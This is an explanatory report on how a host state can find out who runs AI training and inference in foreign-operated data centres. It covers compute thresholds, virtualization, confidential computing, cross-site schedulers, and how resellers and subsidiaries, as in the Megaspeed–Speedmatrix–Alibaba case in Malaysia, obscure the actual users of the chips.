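# Identifying who runs AI workloads in a foreign-operated cloud

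## What a host government can see of a foreign-operated cloud

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. The computers are in data centres, large buildings with heavy supplies of power and cooling, and the customer may be on another continent. Much of the world's artificial intelligence runs on rented machines because the chips it needs (graphics processing units, or GPUs, and other accelerators) are expensive and the heaviest workloads use thousands of them together. The few companies that rent out computing at very large scale worldwide are called hyperscalers, and include Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. Newer, smaller firms that mainly rent out AI chips are called neoclouds.

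A data centre's host state is the country where it is located. When a foreign company runs the machines for foreign customers, the host state's officials can inspect the building and read the electricity meter without learning whose computing is done there. Attribution means establishing what a given workload (a job a customer runs on the machines) is and which firm or state is responsible for it.

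### The layers of a hosted site

Up to four parties share a site. The landlord owns the building and supplies space, power and cooling. The operator runs the computing hardware and rents it out, often as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers run their own software on raw computing capacity. A reseller may buy capacity from the operator and resell it under its own contracts. The tenant is the customer whose workloads run on the chips. A multi-tenant cloud serves many tenants on shared equipment.

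One company, such as a hyperscaler, may own the building, run the machines and sell directly to the tenant. At other sites, separate firms fill these roles, sometimes from different countries. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore cloud firm Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a building owned by the Malaysian company YTL.

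The word "tenant" can mean either whoever leases the data hall, usually the cloud operator, or the customer who rents the chips. A government can have a complete list of tenants in the first sense without knowing who rents the chips.

### Why a host would want attribution

Some governments impose duties when a training run is very large. Training builds or changes a model by computation, while inference runs a finished model to get outputs. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain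 in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre.

A host state could ask for something similar, such as safety tests, of any run that large on its soil. Data centres may be the only leverage many countries have. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) contrasts these countries with the United States, which has jurisdiction over the developers, and the EU, which has a market the developers want. But a host that cannot tell who is running a workload has to rely on AI companies to report their own activity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warns that such reports may be unreliable because the companies have growing incentives to obscure what they do.

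Sanctions raise the same difficulty in a simpler form, since a ban on serving a listed firm works only if somebody can recognise that firm among the customers. Tan reports that on 24 November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry said the country's investment agency would advise every data centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist. The advice leaves operators to identify those companies themselves.

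A host may also have to deal with another government's export controls. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply with new US chip restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). One of those restrictions depends on where a cloud customer's ultimate parent (the company at the top of its corporate group) is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

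Some host governments may not want to know who runs AI workloads in their data centres. Malaysia has drawn nearly US$100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne, and some of the demand behind it comes from Chinese firms that cannot import the chips themselves. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen" under the new US rules. This is one anonymous estimate, but it suggests what a host might fear losing if it looked closely at who uses its data centres.

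### How large a training run is

If a rule applies only to large training runs, the host needs a way to measure them. The method that Erben and colleagues recommend to regulators works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

The chip's data sheet lists its peak speed. For Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, this is close to 10^15 FLOP per second at the usual 16-bit precision. Language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. Recent large training runs have lasted two to four months.

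Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At 40% of peak, a cluster of that size performs about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second and passes the EU's threshold in just under 18 days. At 20% it takes 35 days, and at 60% about 12.

A second method multiplies the number of parameters active in the model by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from) and then by six. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. But the second requires the model's architecture and the size of its training data, which developers tend to treat as trade secrets, so an outside regulator will more often work from the hardware.

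A host might fill in much of the hardware formula for a whole building. Import records could give the number and type of chips, and the electricity meter could give some idea of how long they have been busy. The result is an upper limit on the computation all the tenants did together. If one customer rents those 16,384 chips for 18 days, it crosses the threshold. If twenty customers share them equally for the same period, each uses about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold, though the building and the imports are identical and the power bill may be much the same. The host therefore has to know how the chips were divided among customers to apply its rule.

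### Where the chips are

The best public map of rented AI computing comes from a census of cloud regions, which are clusters of interconnected data centres in one area. Customers choose the region in which their work will run. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues checked the websites and customer interfaces of six hyperscalers to see which regions offered any of five Nvidia chips. They sorted countries into a "Compute North" with chips fit for training, a "Compute South" with older chips better suited to inference, and "Compute Deserts" with no public cloud AI chips.

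The same researchers (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu) widened the exercise in 2025 with *AI Compute Sovereignty*, which covers nine providers with about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the main results.

| | October 2023 | 2025 update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Providers covered | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with such regions | 30 | 33 |
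| of these regions, in the US | 22 | 26 |
| in China | 27 | 22 |
| in the EU | 11 | 27 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the update added three European providers and included chips from several vendors. Some of the apparent growth, especially in Europe, therefore comes from broader coverage. Of the 33 countries (the news site The Decoder reports 32), 24 had hardware suitable for training.

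For a host state, the operators' nationality matters more than the totals. According to The Decoder, US companies ran 87 of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Only 26 of the regions were in the United States and 22 in China, so at least 61 of the US-run regions and 17 of the Chinese-run ones were abroad. Foreign companies therefore ran at least 78 of the 132 regions, or 59%. European companies ran at most six of the 27 regions in the EU.

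The map is already somewhat out of date. S&P Global (2026) counted 15 new regions opened by six large providers in 2025, up from eight in 2024. The OECD, which worked with the Oxford team, has since automated the method. Its software queries the providers' public interfaces for each availability zone, a subdivision of a region with one or more data centres, and grades the zone by the best chip offered there.

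Neither version of the census shows how many chips a region holds. Hyperscalers treat that number as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed, three of them from hyperscalers, would or could supply one. The census also leaves out private clusters and most neoclouds. In 2023 it listed only one region in Malaysia with AI chips, which were of a type from 2017. Three years later Malaysia had 55 data centres in operation, and the census does not cover the kind of firms at the centre of the country's dispute with Washington.

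*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, accounting for 48% of the total value. The paper could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, accounting for 36% of the value. These figures are rough. The search began with "sovereign" computing projects, which probably tilts the sample towards government-backed schemes, and the paper counts Equinix as an operator although it is mainly a landlord. A host government should be able to identify more of the operators in its own territory because it issues the permits, but anyone relying on press reports and announcements will often be unable to establish who runs a site, let alone who rents from it.

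### What the host learns by default

A government can learn from planning and investment approvals where a site is, who is paying for it and how big it is meant to be. In early November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said the country had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, as Mustaffa reports. These were approved projects, however, and by Tan's figures fewer than half were running. The government also still lacked some information about operators. It wanted applicants to disclose who would operate each facility, where it would be and how many GPUs they would bring in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). As reported, these disclosures would not cover the operator's customers.

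The grid company knows how much power a site has contracted for and how much it draws, but the contract can mislead. The former project manager who spoke to Mustaffa said operators may have signed for large amounts of electricity well ahead of demand to lock in the price, with half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. An official reading such a contract would see how much power was contracted but not who the clients were.

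Actual power use is a better guide to activity. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes training as a bursty, very high load and inference as a sustained one, so the pattern on a meter might indicate which kind of work is running. The comparison is qualitative, though, and a single meter records the combined use of everyone in the building.

Chip imports leave a customs record of the goods and the importer. Malaysia has also controlled the export of high-performance US AI chips since 2025. These controls apply at the border, but a chip can serve a new customer every day without leaving its rack. On 12 November 2026, Johari said of a company that buys GPUs for its own use in data centres that "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it, according to AsiaOne. A host can therefore know who imported the chips and still lack grounds to ask who uses them.

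Company filings add some ownership information. Malaysia's register, for instance, lists Megaspeed as the parent of Speedmatrix because Speedmatrix is a Malaysian company. But a customer that rents chips over the internet from abroad generally doesn't need to set up a local company, and without one there is no local filing to look up.

None of these sources routinely identifies a cloud's tenants, though the records of Malaysia's investment agency are a partial exception. Tan reports that the trade ministry relied on those records when it stated that an Indonesian affiliate of Megaspeed was neither an operator nor a "data centre tenant" in Malaysia. The agency must therefore track tenants of some kind, most likely firms that lease halls from a landlord, which would put them at the operator's level.

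### The four links of attribution

To get from a rack of chips to a responsible party, a regulator has to make four connections.

1. **Hardware to account.** Which customer account was using these chips at this time? The operator's own systems hold the answer, since it has to allocate machines and send bills.
2. **Account to legal customer.** Which company or person stands behind the account in law? The operator has the contract and the payment details, unless it sold the capacity through a reseller, in which case they may stop at the reseller's name.
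3. **Legal customer to controlling firm or state.** Who owns or directs that customer? The evidence lies in company registers and ownership documents, often in a third country.
4. **Customer to workload.** Is the customer training a model or running one, and on what scale? Heim and colleagues judge that operators can probably work out both from billing data and basic technical measurements. Finer details, such as what data went into the training, require access to the customer's own code and data.

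A regulator does not always need all four. To enforce sanctions, it has to trace the chips to an account, a legal customer and that customer's controller, but if the controller is on the sanctions list, it hardly matters what the chips were computing. To enforce a safety-testing rule that covers only large training runs, it needs to identify the workload and a legal customer to whom it can address the order. An export control that looks to the ultimate parent depends on the ownership link. Ownership is also the one link for which the operator may have no better evidence than the host, since the operator did not create the ownership records and may have only the customer's word for what they contain.

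## How shared hardware and virtualization separate a workload from a customer account

Nothing on a cloud server identifies the customer using it. The operator's software assigns the machine to an account when an order comes in and reassigns it when that customer has finished. Many clouds also use virtualization, which divides physical machines into separate virtual machines that customers use as their own. An inspector who wants to connect a rack of chips to an account therefore needs the operator's records for the hour in question.

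### From order to running server

Suppose a company rents a server with eight GPUs in another country. It logs in to the operator's website and picks a machine type and a region. In a public cloud, it must also upload its training data to that region so that the data and the chips are in the same place, as Choudhury, Wang and colleagues note in *MAST* (2024), a paper about Meta's own data centres.

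The order goes to the operator's control plane, the set of services that create, change and delete customers' machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has published a description of what happens next in its data centres. Its servers use a design called Nitro. AWS (2024) says Nitro underlies every type of machine its main rental service has launched since the start of 2018.

AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the Nitro Controller, a small separate computer inside each server that receives commands from the control plane. To start a virtual machine, the controller passes the command to the hypervisor, the program that divides the server into virtual machines. The hypervisor reserves memory and processor capacity for the new machine and assigns GPUs to it. AWS authenticates and logs every command sent to the controller. These logs, together with the customer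 database, should be enough to link the hardware to an account.

Some customers rent a whole server without a hypervisor, known as bare metal. Their software runs directly on the main processors, but Nitro cards still control the server's access to the network. These customers are no easier to identify from outside, because the assignment of servers to customers still exists only in the control plane.

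### Whole chips and slices of chips

An operator can give a tenant whole GPUs or parts of them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the first method, called pass-through, in which one virtual machine gets one or more entire GPUs and shares them with no other. Nvidia's driver runs inside the tenant's virtual machine and has exclusive access to those GPUs. The operator knows which GPUs the tenant has, but the tenant's own software sends work to them.

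The other method splits a GPU in hardware. Google Cloud's *Running multi-instance GPUs* describes dividing one chip into up to seven isolated slices and lists Nvidia's GB200 among the supported chips. If an operator rented each slice to a different customer, a site with 50,000 such chips could have 350,000 tenants at once.

Slicing GPUs probably matters little for large training runs. Choudhury and colleagues report that every training job at Meta uses at least one full GPU because of the amount of data involved. A regulator looking for large runs can therefore count in whole GPUs. Enforcing sanctions requires tracking slices too, because a sanctioned firm might need only a seventh of a GPU to run a small model.

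### Private networks on shared cables

A large job needs many servers that constantly exchange data. The operator joins one tenant's machines into a virtual private network. Software lets these machines reach each other and keeps other tenants' machines out, even though all tenants' traffic may pass through the same switches and cables.

AWS encrypts this traffic automatically between servers that have its newer network cards. The keys are readable only in the cards' protected memory, where neither AWS staff nor the customer's own code can reach them. Someone who tapped a cable could measure how much data was moving but couldn't read it. But the operator has to know which virtual network each machine belongs to to deliver the traffic, so it can recognise that several hundred servers in different rows are used by the same customer. No one could tell that by looking at the servers.

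The table below shows who knows what at each stage, assuming that the operator doesn't look inside its tenants' machines.

| Stage | Outside observer | Operator's records | Tenant only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order | At most, an encrypted connection to the operator | Account, payment details, region, type of machine | What the machines are for |
| Allocation | The same racks as before | Which chips the account holds, and since when | Which programs it will run |
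| Running job | The building's total power use | Chip-hours, power draw, volume of network traffic | Code, training data and the model |
| Release | Perhaps a dip in power, if nobody else takes the chips | End time and final bill | Whether the job succeeded, and what it produced |

Cloud operators need no new equipment to collect billing records and similar data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, classes these data as usable now because cloud companies already collect them for commercial reasons. The main weakness is that each company's records cover only its own machines. If a customer rents from three operators, none of them can add up the customer's total use.

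### Jobs that move between sites

Some of the largest operators have built schedulers, programs that decide where and when each job runs. These can make a job's location much less stable than it would be if the customer chose it.

*Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft system designed to treat hundreds of thousands of accelerators around the world as a single pool. The system can pause a training job, save its exact state and resume it in another data centre or region, typically within tens of seconds. It can also shrink a job by having several of its parts take turns on one chip. The user's code doesn't change. The user may not know how many physical chips are running it, and the operator knows more about this than the user does.

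With such a scheduler, a list of which account holds which chips at noon on Monday is a poor guide to the rest of the week. Billing records are better because they accumulate, and Singularity charges for actual use however often a job moves. But a host state would need that total broken down by location. Suppose a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP is split equally between two countries. The run exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but each country's share is only 7.5 × 10^24. If both countries had a threshold like the EU's and counted only computing within their borders, the run would trigger neither.

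Meta's scheduler, MAST, also chooses the region. Staff submit a training job without specifying a location, and MAST finds a region that has both the chips and a copy of the data. Choudhury and colleagues report that before MAST, high-priority demand for GPUs in the most overloaded region was 2.63 times the supply, and that MAST cut this ratio to 0.98. Teams that have used up their quota can still submit low-priority jobs, which run until a higher-priority job needs the chips. Meta's training clusters are therefore always full, and one job replacing another might barely change a site's metered electricity use.

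How much this matters to a host state depends on who the customers are. MAST serves only Meta's own teams, so the responsible company is certain but the location of the work is not. Ordinary public cloud customers still choose their region, and the operator records the choice. The problem is most serious for hyperscalers' own workloads and for services that choose the location for the customer.

In 2024 a job had to run in one region at a time. Choudhury and colleagues wrote that splitting a job across regions made its performance unacceptable, partly because the links between regions had about a tenth of the capacity of those within them. Meta has since begun to spread its training runs over longer distances. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several buildings.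 Each building works on a different part of the training data, and the buildings exchange updates to the model. Only 11.3% of the network traffic has to travel between buildings.

The next step is to link regions. Li and colleagues expect future models to need millions of GPUs, more than any one location can power. They consider regions over 200 kilometres apart, and their test network includes spools of fibre up to 500 kilometres long to simulate the distance. Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor are far closer together. If a company trained a model across the strait, each government would have only part of the run on its territory, and the operator might be the only party with a record of the whole run.

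### What confidential computing hides

The table is based on the assumption that the operator doesn't look inside its tenants' machines, though on an ordinary server it often could. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that when an Nvidia GPU is in its normal mode, administrators of the host machine can read and change the GPU's control registers (small stores of settings and status information) and its memory, which may hold the tenant's data.

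Some operators have given up the ability to inspect customers' virtual machines. AWS states that nobody, however senior, can log in to a Nitro server or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine, and that staff can only use a limited set of logged maintenance commands. According to AWS, the same protection covers data that customers send to a GPU. As a result, engineers who can't diagnose a fault on the live server have to reproduce it elsewhere with the customer's help. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes a newer component that keeps virtual machines apart and whose core operations AWS has verified mathematically. It is available on machines with AWS's Graviton5 processors, and the company plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs.

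AWS might therefore truthfully tell a regulator who asked for a customer's training code that its staff have no way to get it. But AWS designed this restriction and writes the firmware that enforces it, so customers have to trust AWS to keep it in place.

Confidential computing shifts much of that trust to the chipmaker. It encrypts a workload while it is in use, so even the operator can't read it. The main processor, which must be a suitable Intel or AMD model, creates a virtual machine and protects its memory from the rest of the server. The GPU and the driver inside that virtual machine then agree on secret keys. Next, in a step called attestation, the GPU signs a report on its own firmware with a key derived from one burned into the chip at the factory. The tenant checks the signature and compares the report with Nvidia's reference values. If everything matches, the tenant can send in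 its code and data, which stay encrypted as they cross the server. The GPU decrypts them only inside its own protected memory.

Full confidential mode also takes away some of the operator's measurements. Chips have performance counters, which record how hard their different parts are working. Nvidia turns these off in this mode because someone could use them to infer what the chip is doing, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. Remote management tools, which normally give technicians access to almost everything in a server, can retrieve only "anonymous card health-only" information from the GPU. The operator can still stop a workload it can't read by disconnecting the customer's network or cutting power to the chips.

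Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested how well the hiding works on an H100. They wrote a program that acted as a hostile operator and tried to read every address in the GPU's register space, a little over four million. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did (1,042 addresses), while 99.78% returned zero. Most of the registers' functions are not publicly documented, so it is hard to say whether the ones that still returned non-zero values matter.

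The researchers also found that messages between the processor and the GPU leaked information. Nvidia encrypted the content of commands but left most of their metadata readable, so the host could follow the status of each command. The time a transfer took could also reveal something about its size. The team reported these security flaws to Nvidia, and a regulator would be unwise to rely on them because Nvidia has good reason to fix them.

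The operator's commercial records are more reliable evidence. Under confidential computing, the operator still allocates the chips and bills for them, so it can link hardware to an account. Confidential computing mainly limits what the operator can learn about the workload. The operator's records supply every term in the hardware formula for training compute except the share of peak speed achieved. Without the performance counters, the operator may have to guess that share, and the usual range of 20% to 60% means the estimate could vary by a factor of three. The operator also has to assume that the customer was training a model.

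Until recently, confidential computing was awkward for large jobs. Gu and colleagues could use only one GPU at a time on their test machine. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, later supported eight GPUs together but left the links between them unencrypted. The Blackwell generation encrypts those links, and the newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs. The performance penalty looks modest, at least for inference. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that output fell by between 1% and 7.5% in tests of a large language model on Blackwell chips.

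Cloud companies are adopting it. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, a trade press article, lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and eight others as adopters. Their adoption doesn't mean many customers train large models this way yet, but a host state writing rules now should expect some to do so.

Attestation might eventually help regulators too. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further research, customers could use confidential computing to prove particular facts about a workload, such as what training data it used, without revealing anything else. The customer would have to cooperate, so this would be more useful to a host for checking a known tenant's claims than for finding an unknown tenant.

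### A 100-megawatt site with different tenants

A site's total power use leaves much unknown about its workloads. A hypothetical data centre with 50,000 accelerators, each drawing 2 kilowatts including its share of servers, networking and cooling, would draw 100 megawatts with every accelerator busy. For comparison, Malaysia's approved data centres have an average maximum demand of about 200 megawatts.

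Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it. A tenant with 25,000 chips then performs 10^19 FLOP per second and reaches 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A tenant with 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years.

| Chips rented | Power used | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 100 MW | 6 days | 58 days |
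| 25,000 | 50 MW | 12 days | 116 days |
| 2,500 | 5 MW | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 2 MW | 289 days | 7.9 years |

The meter at the gate could read 100 megawatts whether the site has one tenant with all the chips, two with half each or fifty with 1,000 each. Fluctuations in the reading wouldn't show which of these is the case either. Ansari points out that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often identifying training this way would raise a false alarm.

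The third row is the most troublesome for a regulator. A tenant with 2,500 chips uses only a twentieth of the site's power, yet it can pass the EU's threshold in under four months, a normal length for a large training run. The site has room for twenty such tenants. Faster chips would shorten all the times in the table, so an even smaller tenant could pass the threshold unnoticed.

### Shared and dedicated clusters

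Shared hardware hides tenants, but this matters less if the largest training runs take place in well-known, dedicated clusters, as to a large extent they seem to. The research group Epoch AI tracks the biggest AI data centres and tries to establish who owns and uses each one. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. Epoch AI lists Amazon as the site's owner and Anthropic as its only user. Meta owns and uses its Prometheus site. An investigator can identify the company behind most of the work at either site without hypervisor logs.

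Even at this level, the information is incomplete and sometimes inconsistent. Epoch AI lists the owner, SpaceXAI, and two other AI companies, Cursor and Anthropic, as users of Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, but their names alone don't show how they divide the chips. Estimates of the site's power also differ, with 946 megawatts in the November ranking and 1,246 in Epoch AI's database. A planned site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which Epoch AI expected to become the world's largest by computing capacity in November 2027, had no listed owner or user when the group compiled its table in mid-2026.

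Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to verify a site's capacity and construction progress. These sources can't show who rents the chips, so users' names have to come from elsewhere, presumably company announcements and press reports, which can identify famous customers.

Less famous users account for a great deal of AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. These leading developers were growing faster than everyone else, so their combined share may have passed half during 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much each of the five uses, but the other users are too numerous and obscure to estimate in the same way.

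Hardware ownership records don't show who is running a workload. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* warns that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. As ownership concentrates in a few companies that rent out computing power, the owner's name becomes less informative about who is using the hardware.

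Sharing therefore probably hides mid-sized runs more than frontier ones, which is only modestly reassuring for a host state. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Prometheus are all American-owned sites in the United States, where the government has authority over both the operator and the developer. A country that hosts foreign clouds is more likely to have sites of the size in the example above, where a run large enough to trigger the EU's rules could occupy a small part of the building.

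A dedicated cluster makes the host's task easier. If one customer rents the whole site, the electricity meter and import records cover only that customer's computing, so the host needs a single name from the operator instead of a history of which account used which chips. But the customer isn't always publicly known, as with Alibaba's reported use of chips run by Speedmatrix, and the name the operator supplies may be a reseller's.

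## How resellers and subsidiaries hide who is behind an account

An operator's billing system can tie every chip-hour to an account, but the account is in the name of whoever signed the contract. That party may be renting for itself, for another company in its group, or for its own customers, so a regulator relying on billing records may identify the wrong user. The operator has little commercial reason to ask who the user is as long as the bills are paid.

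### Four meanings of "customer"

Suppose a German carmaker's subsidiary in Singapore rents 500 GPUs in Malaysia so that an engineering contractor in India can train a parking system. One family owns most of the carmaker's shares. The Singapore subsidiary is the legal customer because it signed the contract. The carmaker is its ultimate parent. The family members are the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the subsidiary. The contractor is the actual user because it logs in and runs the job. Nobody is hiding anything, but a host state that saw only the account name would record a customer from Singapore.

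Who a regulator needs to identify depends on the rule. In this example, the regulator would need to know where the carmaker is headquartered to apply the US restriction on remote access, and the family members' names to apply sanctions against a person. A safety-testing rule would have to apply to whoever directs the training, which could be the carmaker or the contractor.

An investigator who starts from the legal customer can trace the company's owners through successive layers of shareholders, or trace its customers through successive layers of resale. Company registers help only with tracing owners, because buying computing time from a firm gives the buyer no stake in it. A host that demanded full ownership details from every account holder would learn who owns a reseller, but it would also need the reseller's customer list to find out who uses the chips.

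Foreign subsidiaries are a common obstacle to tracing who owns the company behind an account. Large companies set them up for tax reasons, to employ local staff or to sign local contracts. For each shareholder that is itself a company, the investigator must check another register, often in another country. A shell company, which has little or no business of its own, makes the search harder because it may have no staff, premises or trading history to compare with its paperwork. Shell companies also have lawful uses, such as holding shares, and a newly formed company with a genuine project can look much like one.

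Resellers and neoclouds can block the downward search. A neocloud that leases space from a landlord runs its own control plane, so the landlord's records end with the neocloud. The neocloud's own records may end with a reseller. Each party knows the parties it contracts with, and none needs to know the whole chain to do business. When the parties are in different countries, the host's legal powers may not reach all of them.

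### Megaspeed's owners and landlords

The Singapore neocloud Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix illustrate both searches. Megaspeed's website advertises a "Public AI Platform" that rents out Nvidia GPUs and virtual servers. The company became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026).

Megaspeed's sole owner is Swiftdata, according to the company filings described in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Swiftdata is a Singapore company formed in October 2023 that lists hosting services as its main activity. The same two Singapore citizens are the only officers of both companies. The article does not name Swiftdata's shareholders.

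In October 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed's ownership. He alleged that the company was a spin-off of 7Road, which he described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. His office's press release appears in swark.today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025). Megaspeed's former name is consistent with his account but doesn't show who owns the company now.

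Lists of officers can also mislead. AsiaOne cites media reports that Alice Huang ended an eight-month term as Megaspeed's managing director in late 2023. US agents interviewed her as its chief executive in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, according to *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) on the blog Bot Mutiny. All three accounts could be true if she changed roles, but someone who checked only the list of directors in 2024 might have missed her.

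The first layer below Megaspeed is its landlords. Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records with 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest. An agreement with YTL covers 96 megawatts for seven years at US$897 million. The records also include leases with Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science, worth between US$53 million and US$122 million each, and a proposed deal for another 100-megawatt site. Each landlord would have known about only part of Megaspeed's business.

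Speedmatrix supplied the hardware itself. Its largest listed orders, totaling about US$2.5 billion, went to Aivres Systems, a Californian company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US blacklist.

The records also include cloud-services agreements worth about US$300 million between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. Speedmatrix had the machines, so it was probably the seller in at least some of these agreements. If Malaysia had asked it to name the customer under such a contract, it could truthfully have named another Megaspeed company.

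### Alibaba's place in the chain

Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, appears repeatedly in the records as the customer. Some of its entries closely match Speedmatrix's hardware orders. One Apex agreement covers 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips. Another adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop here is 10^15 FLOP per second). Dividing that capacity by the 249 Nvidia GB300 modules Speedmatrix ordered in July 2025 gives exactly 180 petaflops per module, which is the peak speed of one 72-GPU GB300 rack at 16-bit precision.

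These matches make it likely that Speedmatrix was buying hardware for a particular customer, but they don't prove that Apex used those machines, since Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead. They also suggest that a regulator with a neocloud's purchase orders and customer contracts could connect much of the hardware to a legal customer without examining any servers. Malaysian customs should already have had a record of any hardware that arrived.

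Apex may have helped finance the equipment as well as being a customer. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of US$2.12 billion for 615 modules and US$1.52 billion for 440 systems, or about US$3.45 million per unit in each case. Speedmatrix's GB300 modules cost about US$3.2 million each, or US$3.8 million with the additional components. If the units were comparable, the deposits were large enough to pay for most of the equipment.

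In May, before Reuters published its account of the records, the short-seller Culper Research alleged that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper stood to profit from a fall in Nvidia's share price, so its claims need independent support. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) cites corporate records that provide some support. In June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment to Apex as security in case it failed to meet certain contractual obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026.

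A pledge of this kind falls outside all four meanings of "customer". A lender with a claim on the machines may have considerable influence over their operator without owning any of its shares. Apex would show up in a search of the pledges on Speedmatrix's assets, but not in a search for Speedmatrix's parent.

The same companies therefore give different answers depending on whose contract the regulator reads:

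| | Landlord's lease | Neocloud's service contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal customer | Speedmatrix | Apex |
| Highest company identified | Swiftdata | Alibaba |
| Beneficial owner | No name in AsiaOne's account of the filings | Probably no single majority owner, as Alibaba's shares trade publicly |
| Actual user | The neocloud's customers | Perhaps Alibaba's own staff, perhaps others |

The last cell is vague because Alibaba is a cloud provider too. Apex could have rented the chips for Alibaba's engineers or to serve Alibaba's customers, and serving customers would add at least one more layer. Reuters could not establish who ultimately used all the equipment.

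### Chip diversion and remote rental

Megaspeed is suspected of both diversion and remote rental, two separate activities that news reports often mention together. Diversion means physically moving chips to a place or user that export controls forbid. In remote rental, the chips stay in Malaysia or another permitted country and the customer uses them over the internet. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) describes many South-East Asian neoclouds, including Megaspeed, as offering remote access to Chinese clients. The contracts that Reuters reviewed date from 2024 and 2025, before the United States introduced its remote-access rule.

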